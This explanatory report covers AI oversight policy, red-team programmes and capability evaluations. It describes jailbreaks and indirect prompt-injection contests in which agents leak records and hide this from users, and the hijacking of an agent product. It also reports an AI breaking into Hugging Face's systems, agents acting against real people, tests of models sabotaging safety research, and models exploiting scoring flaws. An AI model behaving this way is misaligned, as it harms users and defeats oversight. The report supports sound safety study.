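The AI Act gives the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, the strongest powers of any body in the table. The Commission can demand a developer's documentation. If the documentation isn't enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may extend to source code. It can then require the developer to comply with the act or to reduce a serious risk. As a last resort, it can make the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines for developers of general-purpose models go up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

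The duties on developers began in August 2025, but the act delayed the powers to enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The postponement that the Commission proposed in November 2025 mainly concerned high-risk uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, and did not change the August 2026 date for general-purpose models.

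Developers can release a model in the EU without prior approval, and the Commission's strongest measures come after it has found a problem. This approach suits faults that appear slowly and that developers can correct on their own servers, but it works poorly for open-weight models because a recall doesn't remove copies that people have already downloaded.

Regulators may also be unwilling to use the powers they have. The FAA had full authority over the 737 MAX but still deferred to Boeing. Schwab and colleagues discuss the analyst Anton Leicht's view that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile, because most of the companies are American and the US government treats control over its AI industry as a strategic matter. A European official who considers withdrawing a leading American model will face pressure from the US government, the company, and European businesses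 that have built products on the model.

### What the September accord promises

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed an accord, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", at the White House. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for SpaceX, which owns xAI.

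The companies promised "robust internal controls" to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended. They also promised to have staff with enough authority to stop models from hacking into other systems. Each company would hire an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a committee of its board would review the internal and external auditors' reports. Some of the companies were already doing parts of this or had previously promised to, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

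Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement is one page long and states no consequences for a company that ignores it, as The News International pointed out in *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding". When reporters asked what would happen if someone misused a model, he said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would respond. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that he did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which usually pursues American companies for deceiving consumers.

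The accord originally had no dates. The six companies accepted some after meeting on 3 December with the administration's Super Intelligence Force, the task force that oversees the accord. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire its external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to convene the board committee. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, observes that the promises remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

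A deadline for hiring an auditor is easier to check than a general promise of responsibility. But the accord lets the company choose and pay its auditor, a weakness it shares with Gujarat's old system, and it does less than Illinois to compensate for this. The White House has not set a common standard for the audits or required companies to publish the results. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, called this part of the deal a "giant loophole" and asked who would audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance services and would gain from a rule that auditors be accredited, but her question is fair.

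### Two proposals in the Senate

On the day of the signing, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, tried to pass a much stronger bill. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 would have created an AI Safety Board with 45 days' access to a model before its release. Warner asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a fast procedure meant for bills that nobody opposes. Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, objected, which was enough to block it. Warner promised to keep pushing, but expected Congress to be away until after the elections of 3 November, as Belmore reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (2026). Since a single senator could block the request, its failure is weak evidence of how the bill would do in an ordinary vote.

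Cruz was also negotiating a separate draft with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes its terms, which Reuters learned from people close to the talks. Developers of the most capable models would owe a duty of care, which would require them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the senators were discussing whether the commerce secretary could request proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps.

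No bill text had appeared by mid-September, and the negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. By the end of the month the talks had stalled. In *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), Cruz said that a committee could take up the bill only in the "lame duck" session, between the election and the start of the new Congress. Even a bipartisan bill would need to get past the president, who opposes regulation. NPR reported that on the day of the accord he promised a Washington audience that he would never hold back a technology he expects to outdo the industrial revolution.

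In one day, the companies made promises with no penalties for breaking them, one senator stopped a bill that would have given the government early access, and two other senators admitted that their own, stronger draft was stuck. The accord includes a line suggesting that turning its steps into law may make sense over time. Zuckerberg called it a start.

### When the evaluator misses its deadline

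OpenAI's blueprint for federal law, published on 2 June 2026, would require the most capable models to go through the American centre's evaluation before public release, once the centre has enough expertise and staff. The centre could recommend changes but not block a release. The developer would decide, then publish the findings and its response. Any law that requires evaluation before release also has to settle what happens if the evaluator doesn't finish in time. Under the blueprint, if the centre missed a statutory deadline because it lacked people or equipment, or for other reasons, the developer could release the model without penalty.

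In Khan's view, this makes a "mandatory" evaluation nearly advisory. A developer that disagrees with a finding can still release the model if it explains why, and if the finding doesn't arrive in time, no explanation is required. The requirement is therefore weakest when the centre has the most work, which may well be when several developers are racing to release new models.

Suppose the centre can complete 12 evaluations a year and developers submit 20 models. If a model may ship once the deadline passes, eight models a year reach the public unexamined. If models must wait, the backlog grows by eight a year until the centre hires more people or does shallower work. Understaffing therefore exposes the public to unexamined risks under the first rule and causes delays for developers and their customers under the second.

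The rule also affects whether developers want the centre to be well staffed. Every developer has a commercial reason to lobby for more evaluators if models have to wait for the centre to finish its evaluation. If models ship on time even when the evaluation is unfinished, a developer loses little when Congress cuts the centre's budget, and it could even gain by submitting a model in the busiest month or answering the evaluators' questions slowly. But a developer may support more funding without that incentive. OpenAI has proposed release by default and has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money.

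A serious argument for OpenAI's position is that if silence meant refusal, a government could stop a model by doing nothing. It would not have to state a reason, and the company would have no decision to challenge in court. An administration that disliked one developer could delay its model while letting a favoured rival's through. This danger is plausible because the centre's staff report informally to the White House. Khan accepts that avoiding a single government censor is a legitimate aim, but points out that the design removes the only hard stop in the system.

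American merger law offers a more balanced model. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and wait, usually for 30 days, and may then go ahead if the agencies have done nothing. But the agencies can extend the wait by demanding more documents, which gives overworked officials more time, and they can ask a court to stop the deal. OpenAI's blueprint also lets a release go ahead if officials don't respond, but it provides for neither an extension nor a power to go to court over the release.

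Khan suggests replacing automatic approval with a time-limited extension. Legislators could also pause the review period while a developer withholds material the evaluators have asked for, and require the centre to give written reasons for any extension so that a company could appeal. In the meantime, they could allow the model's release to a small number of customers. None of this would help much if the centre remained too small, because it would use every extension and still run out of time.

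More money would solve only part of the staffing problem. A draft House bill, the Great American AI Act from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, implies funding of roughly $100 million a year, ten times the current budget. Khan thinks computing costs would be manageable at that level, since testing a model takes much less computing than training one. But experts, whom companies can pay far more, are scarce, and so are secure facilities for classified work. Hiring from the companies would help, but it would also bring back the conflicts of interest that cooling-off periods are supposed to prevent.

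The June executive order allows an evaluation window of 30 days and Warner's bill allows 45, but even the most limited audit that Brundage and colleagues describe can take longer. Even a fully staffed evaluator might finish on time only by narrowing its questions, and its report would then leave out whatever is slow to test.

### Standards, liability or disclosure

One argument for binding government standards is that they apply to every developer, so a careful one doesn't lose customers to its rivals by taking precautions. They also work before harm happens, which is decisive in the worst cases, because neither compensation nor a published report can undo an engineered epidemic. Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic proposed a system modelled on the FAA, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of models that fail its tests. Because a leading developer asked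 for this power, it is harder to claim that no company could work under it, although large companies can also afford to comply with rules that would keep smaller ones out.

The standards are hard to write. Khan points out that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control, or how far AI systems are speeding up their own development. OpenAI wants the centre to work out the methods with the companies being measured, but if those companies largely write the test, the government's approval lends authority to the industry's own preferences. Firm rules written too early could also fix in law a test that is obsolete a year later. House Speaker Mike Johnson has already described the proposals in an earlier House report on AI as "rendered obsolete" by technical progress.

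Supporters of voluntary commitments backed by liability start from that uncertainty. They argue that companies know their own models best and can change their controls within days. Courts can find a company careless without a complete rulebook, and a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to look for dangers that no regulator has listed. Commitments such as the September accord could strengthen liability, because a court could treat them as evidence of what a reasonable developer does. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told NPR that the accord was meant to balance regulation with the freedom that innovation needs, including innovation in safety.

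Liability is already a practical concern for AI developers. Anthropic's prospectus for its planned share sale warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". OpenAI faces a class action in California over an incident in which its AI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The plaintiffs argue that the company cannot avoid liability by saying the AI acted autonomously.

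Liability is an incomplete substitute for regulation, and voluntary promises don't fill the gaps. The law on harm by autonomous systems is unsettled, so a company cannot easily predict what carelessness will cost it. A victim may be unable to show which model caused the damage, or what the developer knew. And a company cannot pay more than it owns, which could be far less than the damage from a catastrophe, so liability deters the largest risks least. OpenAI's blueprint rejects "blanket safe harbors" from liability, but Khan notes that the blueprint does not define the standard of care or settle whether following the framework would protect a company in court.

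California chose to require disclosure first and leave other rules for later. Legislators don't yet know what to require, and disclosure is meant to give them the evidence. It can also start immediately. Khan rates transparency the most "build-ready" part of OpenAI's blueprint, because developers' published frameworks, SB 53 and the EU's code of practice already provide templates. Disclosure also supports the other two approaches, since a court needs documents to judge whether a developer was careless and a regulator needs them to write a sensible standard.

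The weakness of this approach is that it leaves further steps until later. Legislators who have passed a disclosure law may feel that they have dealt with the problem, and the next step can take a long time even when leading figures in both parties want one, as the stalled Senate talks show. The developer also writes the report and decides what to redact. Khan would have the developer file a complete version confidentially with a regulator, and have someone other than the company settle disputes over redactions.

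Disclosure and liability together seem a reasonable start for harms that a developer can reverse, and they do less damage if legislators have misjudged the technology. They are much less convincing for irreversible harms, where somebody has to be able to block a release, even on imperfect measurements. An evaluator with only an advisory role cannot do this, and even one with the power to forbid a release probably won't do it well with ten people and thirty days.

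The order in which Congress acts may matter as much as which approach it prefers. Both OpenAI's blueprint and the Senate draft would override state laws. Congress can do that with one sentence of legislation, but developing federal tests and assembling the staff to run them would take years. Khan warns that if the override comes first, the state duties will disappear before anything federal can replace them. Developers would then have fewer obligations than under SB 53 during the years when the new evaluator was least able to check on them.

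## Red-team programmes

Oversight bodies can act only on failures that someone has found. In a red-team programme, developers or governments recruit people to attack an AI system, with agreed targets and rules, so that the developer can fix the flaws these people find.

### From war games to language models

The "red" in "red team" goes back to the Prussian army, which in 1812 adopted a tabletop war game with blue pieces for its own troops and red ones for the enemy, according to Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta's *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025). During the Cold War, a red team played the Soviet Union in simulations that the RAND Corporation ran for the US government. In the 1980s the National Security Agency brought the idea to computer security, where independent evaluators played attackers trying to get into classified systems. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) suggested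 similar exercises for AI.

Few people in AI knew the term "red-teaming" before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Within a year, the DEF CON hacker conference had hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise until then, and President Biden had signed an executive order that mentioned red-teaming eight times. The order defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) criticises this definition for not specifying which flaws to look for, who should look or what should happen afterwards.

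Majumdar and colleagues think red teaming narrowed as it moved into AI. Military red teams also questioned whether a plan was sound, whereas AI red teams mostly attack a finished model. A red team in the older sense would have asked the hospital whether it needed an AI triage tool at all, which is close to the question Green wants agencies to answer in writing.

### Audits, benchmarks and bug bounties

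A red team produces a list of failures, with no standard for when the list is complete, whereas an audit judges whether a company meets a standard. Feffer and colleagues cite a warning that people share less about a system's weaknesses if they mistake red-teaming for an audit. This makes sense, since an engineer who expects a verdict has a reason to keep quiet about the weaknesses that a red team most needs to hear about.

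A benchmark is a fixed set of test items that anyone can score the same way each time. It is good for comparing models but becomes less useful as attackers change their methods. Developers can use red-team findings to build a new one. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get past a model's safeguards. OpenAI built the test from earlier red-teaming exercises to replace an easier benchmark.

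Companies also run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for each qualifying fault they report. The company receives only what outsiders choose to report, so it may never learn which parts of the system nobody tried. A red-team programme assigns people to targets, so its organisers can at least record where they looked. The two overlap in practice, and developers often count a bounty as part of their red-teaming.

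### How a programme runs

The sponsor first chooses which harms to look for. Feffer and colleagues examined six early exercises and found that broad targets, such as "harmful" behaviour, were more common than specific ones. Sponsors hoped that a broad brief would produce variety, but some testers who were short of time kept returning to whatever was easy to provoke. Involving an outside body in choosing the harms can change the result a lot, because it may add a harm that the developer doesn't know about or would prefer not to examine.

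The choice of testers also affects what a programme finds. Some sponsors handpick specialists, others recruit a crowd, and others use language models as attackers. Crowds sometimes include skilled testers whom a recruiter would have missed. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the best performer in the original contests of Gray Swan, a company that tests models for developers, was a lawyer from Melbourne. But attacking an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot, and Gray Swan's chief executive told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to do it.

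Language is another gap, since most testing is in English. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) describes an alliance that Microsoft has set up with universities and regional experts. A Somali-speaking nurse might find faults in the triage tool much faster than a security engineer would.

The sponsor decides how much access testers get and sets the rules for the test. Deeper access helps testers find more flaws per hour, but some of those flaws will be out of reach for an ordinary attacker. The rules also have to keep the test itself from doing damage. Gray Swan runs its contests in simulated environments and checks beforehand whether an agent could escape from them. A person must operate each agent, and Gray Swan bars anyone who ignores an agent's misbehaviour. The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes how agents under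 test there acted against real people and organisations in July 2026, when they had open internet access and some safety filters switched off.

Access can also shrink from one model to the next. Anthropic let the British institute test Mythos 5, but in September 2026 it did not give the institute Mythos 5.1 before release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

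Everyone should agree on what counts as a failure before testing starts. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026), a guide from the testing vendor Scale AI, recommends scoring the request separately from the model's response. Refusing a network defender's legitimate request then also counts as a failure, so a developer can't get a perfect score with a model that refuses everything.

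Testers and developers often disagree about how serious a failure is. Days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the well-known hacker Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots and claimed to have broken its safeguards. Anthropic replied that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only public information, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. It also said that getting a model to continue past a refusal does not disable its classifiers, the separate automated systems that block dangerous requests.

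Anthropic has since published a draft severity scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It runs from 0 to 4 and adds up how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, how many tasks it works on, how easily they could turn it into an attack and how easily they could discover it. Reviewers can raise the resulting level but not lower it. A developer that grades its own failures still has a reason to score them low, so an outside grader could make the scores more reliable.

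Only the developer can repair the system, but an outsider can check whether the repair worked. The British institute took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request in its test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked, The Decoder reported. Developers also retest for old faults. For example, OpenAI checked GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks found in earlier testing periods.

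The last step is to report the findings. Feffer and colleagues examined six exercises and found published examples of specific failures for only three. There are good reasons to withhold a working attack, but those reasons don't apply to the number of failures, their severity or how many the developer has fixed. An outside body with the right to publish could release that information without helping attackers.

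### Two government programmes

In July 2025 the American government's testing centre, then called CAISI, attacked ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the centre found two new security flaws. The centre at first thought attackers couldn't use them because other protections would block the attack. It then combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, and this worked about half the time. In some circumstances, an attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

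A team that tested only the model, or only the conventional software around it, would probably have missed this. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues for similar reasons that AI red-teaming should be a specialised branch of computer-security red-teaming and should test the conventional software too.

The British institute's work with OpenAI lasted longer. From May to August 2025, the institute tested safeguards against biological misuse and met with OpenAI about once a week. OpenAI supplied unreleased prototypes, model versions with some guardrails removed and the written reasoning of its internal monitors. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The institute attacked the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked them again. The institute filed more than a dozen detailed reports, which led to product fixes, corrections to how OpenAI enforced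 its policies and further training of its classifiers.

By the end, according to OpenAI, UK AISI could find a general way past the whole system only with sophisticated techniques that set off many warnings. OpenAI had an interest in reporting a good result. But the institute separately reports that its biosecurity work with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, so the work was clearly more than a formality.

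### Two public competitions

Gray Swan has also run large contests with government institutes and developers, in which participants tried to make AI agents break their rules, for example by leaking a patient's records. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on the first contest. In the second, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), participants could attack only by planting instructions in material the agent would read, such as an email or a web page.

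| | Contest of March–April 2025 | Contest reported in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | More than 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

In both contests, every model failed at least once and about 3% of attempts succeeded. The later contest was stricter, however. In most of its scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final answer also hid it from the user. In the 2025 contest, automated systems judged entries first, and participants could appeal to human experts from the British institute.

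In the later contest, attackers succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks on other models. Those that had succeeded against Opus worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while those that had succeeded against weak models rarely worked on strong ones. One family of near-identical attacks succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

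The organisers gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and gave the full data to the British and American institutes. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* explains that real attackers keep adapting, so a fixed test soon underestimates them. A new contest in October 2026 offered $300,000 in prizes, with fresh scenarios every week.

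### What a finding proves

A successful attack proves that a system can fail in a particular way, but not how often it will do so or how much harm would result. Dziemian and colleagues repeated winning attacks on the same model and found that many did not work again.

The case of Fable 5 shows how much can depend on judging the harm a jailbreak could do. Before the model's release on 9 June 2026, government testers in the United States and Britain and other organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking Anthropic's new models. According to Quartz, Anthropic said none of them had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviour. The US government then learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June the government barred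 foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the related, less restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration. If so, the bypass gave attackers little they didn't already have. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, but it was right to compare the model with others, because a safeguard can fail without making anyone more dangerous.

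Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and American government researchers tested both the old and new safeguards. The government lifted its restrictions on 30 June. However, the new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

### What zero failures prove

A clean result is much weaker evidence than it looks. If the triage vendor runs 3,000 randomly chosen cases through its tool and finds no failures, it can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For 3,000 trials, that is 0.1%, and a tool that failed more often would produce such a clean run less than about 5% of the time.

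This limit would mean up to about one failure every five days at a hospital with 200 patients a day, but up to 10,000 failures a day for a general-purpose model with 10 million uses a day. Testers would need 30 million trials without a failure to bring the limit down to one failure a day at that scale.

Even this limit holds only if the trials are independent random draws from the way people will use the system, and red-team trials are not. A tester who tries 500 versions of one idea learns far less than they would from 500 independent trials. Attackers, unlike ordinary users, search for the rare input that works, and once they find it they can reuse it or post it online. A failure that would come up once in a billion ordinary conversations could then happen thousands of times in a day.

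Red-team results can also overstate risk. Testers spend all their time attacking, which few users do, so a success rate of 8.5% in a contest does not mean that 8.5% of ordinary uses go wrong. Dziemian and colleagues also gave their attackers more information than real ones would usually have. They regard their rates as an upper limit for single-exchange attacks. But successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the contest, so more attempts would probably have produced more successful attacks.

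A claim of zero failures also depends on what the testers were counting. 0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for AI models, found that 11 jailbreaks it already knew about worked on Fable 5 on its first day (Hall, 2026, *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*). This is compatible with Anthropic's statement, since the 11 may all have been non-universal, but a reader who remembered only "thousands of hours" and "none" would have been badly misled.

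Red-team reports are more informative when they include how much work an attack took. For certain kinds of malicious request, UK AISI found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. It has also found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. These findings suggest that safeguards can make attacks much harder, but nobody has yet shown that they can prevent them entirely.

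### Is it security theatre?

Some critics think red-teaming mainly reassures people. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) describes the worry that the practice is "security theater", a performance that distracts the public from the reckless release of harmful technology. A company can announce thousands of hours of testing without disclosing what the testers looked for, what they found or what it fixed. It can also choose easy targets. Majumdar and colleagues, who favour red-teaming, say it becomes "merely a performative exercise" unless the organisation tracks the findings, fixes the important ones and checks that the fixes work.

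The best reply is that developers have fixed flaws that red teams found. The American centre's attack on ChatGPT Agent worked half the time until OpenAI closed the flaws, and OpenAI's own engineers had not found the attack first. Hall also reports that 130 known jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.7 and 91 on Opus 4.8, compared with 11 on Fable 5. The figure for Fable 5 is a minimum, because the suspension cut the testing short, and red-teaming was not the only cause of the improvement. Still, it is hard to see how developers could defend against attacks that nobody had shown them.

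Feffer and colleagues accept that companies may use red-teaming effectively in private. Their charge of theatre is against people who offer it as an answer to every safety concern. That seems right. A programme deserves credit for the failures it found and the repairs that someone outside the company has confirmed, not for hours of testing announced in a press release.

### Testers without an invitation

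*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) had already set out in more detail the safe harbour for good-faith testers that Bommasani and colleagues recommend. It asks developers for two promises. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith research in the public interest, as long as the researchers follow established practice for disclosing security flaws. A technical safe harbour would stop the developer from closing the researchers' accounts.

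The main difficulty is who decides what counts as good faith. Under the policies Meta and Anthropic had at the time, each company decided alone, so a researcher who embarrassed it had to rely on its goodwill. The proposal would end the companies' sole discretion.

Developers have a fair concern about the technical promise, because a researcher probing a model looks much like a criminal doing the same, and account bans are themselves a safeguard. In the British institute's work with OpenAI, part of the reassurance was that anyone trying to develop an attack would trigger warnings and eventually lose access. Researchers could register in advance with a university or public body that vouches for them, but this would exclude people such as the Melbourne lawyer unless registration were easy.

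Bug bounties offer some protection, but the company sets the terms. Anthropic now invites security researchers to submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through the bounty platform HackerOne. Anthropic also decides which findings are in scope, so the scheme is less useful to someone who thinks the company is focusing on the wrong harms.

### The strain on testers

Red-teaming can be distressing work. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) compares it with content moderation, in which workers review other people's disturbing posts. Red-teamers have to produce the material themselves, often by playing a role in conversation with the model. They then record what they saw and how harmful it could be, and start again. Many are not full-time employees of the companies they work for and may lack benefits that cover mental healthcare.

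In interviews for *AURA* (2024), a study of people who work with harmful content, the better workers were at red-teaming a model, the worse they could feel about what they had made it produce. One preferred a prepared list of prompts because it meant "I didn't come up with this". That is a sensible way to cope, but it makes red-teaming closer to running a benchmark, because nobody is inventing new attacks.

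Teams can divide the work according to people's strengths, and sponsors can pay for counselling and limit how long anyone spends on the worst subjects. The reasons are practical as well as moral, because a tester who can no longer face a subject may quietly avoid it, and the programme will then record no failures there.

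## Regular capability assessments

Unlike a red-team exercise, a capability assessment repeats a fixed measurement, so people can use it to compare one model with the next and both with a threshold. Testers usually call such measurements "evaluations", and they use that word for tests of what a model can do, what it tends to do, and whether its safeguards hold.

Telling a heart attack from indigestion is a matter of ability for the model behind the triage tool. The model may be able to rank patients fairly but still tend to favour those who describe their symptoms fluently, which is a matter of propensity. If a patient can persuade the model to raise their priority, its safeguards have failed.

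Testers measure a model's ability by switching off safeguards, supplying good tools and pushing for the best performance they can get. They measure its propensity by putting it in a realistic situation and watching what it does. They test safeguards by leaving them on and attacking them, as red teams do. These conditions conflict, so one test can rarely measure all three. Any bad tendency the model has can also do more damage during an ability test, because the safeguards are off, as several organisations found in 2026.

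In a capability assessment, success is stronger evidence than failure. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a model that completes a task has shown it has the ability, so the result is a lower bound on what the model can do. Failure is weaker evidence because the model may only have lacked a tool or a better prompt.

Propensity tests have a similar weakness. Clauday's *UK AISI Tested Whether Claude Models Sabotage Safety Research* describes a test that gave four Claude models, working as agents on safety research, a credible chance to undermine it quietly. None did so unprompted. The testers also gave the models partly sabotaged work to see whether they would continue the sabotage. The absence of unprompted sabotage, like a clean red-team result, is weak evidence about other tasks or later models.

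### From a named harm to a decision

The firm Irregular tests unreleased models for frontier developers. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes an assessment built around a malicious employee at a medium-sized company who wants sensitive data from a production database. Irregular and its partners had identified this as an important real-world risk. An assessment needs a harm this specific, because nobody can build a test for "cyber risk" in general.

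The developer then needs a capability threshold. For this harm, it might be the point at which an employee with no hacking experience could carry out the theft with the model's help. The developer should set the threshold before the test, since otherwise it could choose one just above the model's score.

The next step is to choose the tasks. Irregular's scenario required the model to scout the company's systems, find and use private keys, learn about the target, extract the data and try to avoid detection. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, suggests in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that outsiders review whether such tasks measure the right thing. Many cyber tests are "capture the flag" exercises, where the model must retrieve a hidden piece of data, and a model might be good at these puzzles without being much use to a real attacker. Reviewers can also catch tests that are too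 easy to give any warning or too hard to detect a danger that already exists.

Testers then try to draw out the model's full ability, a step called elicitation. They give it tools, time and computing power, and rewrite prompts that confuse it. UK AISI found that raising the usual limits on computing power changes how capable an agent appears and how fast the most advanced models appear to improve. The software used to run the tests also affects scores. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), OpenAI's o3 scored about 17% lower on the same tasks after METR moved them to a different testing program.

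A raw score is hard to interpret without a comparison with people. Testers can check whether novices with the model do better than novices with only a search engine, or they can time experts on the same tasks the model was given. The first method is closer to the harm in Irregular's scenario, but the second is easier to repeat for every new model.

Finally, someone has to decide how to respond to the score. Under the frameworks that the Frontier Model Forum describes, when a model crosses a threshold, its developer strengthens the safeguards, tests them and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable for further training or release. If a model scores just below a threshold, it makes sense to have outsiders repeat the test, because a small error could change the decision.

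### METR's measurement of Claude Opus 4.6

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model succeeds at 50% of the time. Task length is how long a skilled person would need to complete the task. The January 2026 version uses 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering and research.

METR records which tasks a model completes and fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person time *t*, the model's chance of success is roughly 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), where the time horizon *h* is the task length at which that chance is one half, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

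Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) puts the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, at about 12 hours. METR first reported about 14.5 hours, then corrected a mistake in regularisation, a statistical step meant to keep a fitted curve from following noise. The estimate for the previous model, Opus 4.5, was 320 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes.

A model with a 12-hour horizon would fail half the time if given 12 hours of work, so no one could leave it to do that work alone. By October 2026, METR judged that some newer models probably had horizons of 16 hours or more, but only 3 to 4 hours if they had to succeed 80% of the time. Even an 80% success rate would be far too low for a hospital, though 50% may be enough for an attacker who can easily try again.

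The choice of tasks also affects the result. When METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes and an early GPT-4 version's fell by more than half, although neither model had changed. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. Reviewers who checked apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours judged at least 16% of them illegitimate, typically because the model had exploited a flaw in the scoring. The measure is therefore good for following a trend, but a developer should be wary of basing a release decision on the difference between an 11-hour and a 13-hour horizon.

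### How often to test

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models asks developers that sign it to assess a model fully before putting it on the market and to run lighter tests at trigger points during development. They must also send the AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model hasn't changed. They review their safety framework at least once a year.

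Companies' own frameworks tie assessments more to specific triggers than to fixed intervals. The Frontier Model Forum says that developers bring in outside assessors when they expect the tests to be most informative, and it sets no interval. Anthropic's policy of October 2024, which it has since revised, called for a full assessment after either a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months' worth of improvements from fine-tuning and elicitation.

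The faster AI capabilities improve, the more they can change between tests. If an ability doubles every *d* months and testers measure it every *T* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*d*) between tests. With a doubling time of four months, it grows by a factor of about 2.8 in six months and 8 in a year.

Metavert reports that, in METR's latest fit, the time horizon has doubled about every 129 days since 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days. METR's January fit to models released since 2024 gave a shorter doubling time of 89 days.

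| Doubling time | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 158 days (slow end of the interval) | 2.2 times | 5.0 times |
| 129 days (latest fit) | 2.7 times | 7.1 times |
| 104 days (fast end of the interval) | 3.4 times | 11.4 times |
| 89 days (January fit, models since 2024) | 4.2 times | 17 times |

Suppose a developer tests its models every six months and has decided to strengthen its safeguards once they reach a time horizon of 40 hours. Its best model is now at 12 hours. If the horizon doubles every 129 days, the next test would measure about 32 hours, which is below the threshold. The developer's models would pass 40 hours about six weeks later, but it wouldn't find out until the following test, when they would be at about 85 hours. By then, they would have been over the threshold for more than four months.

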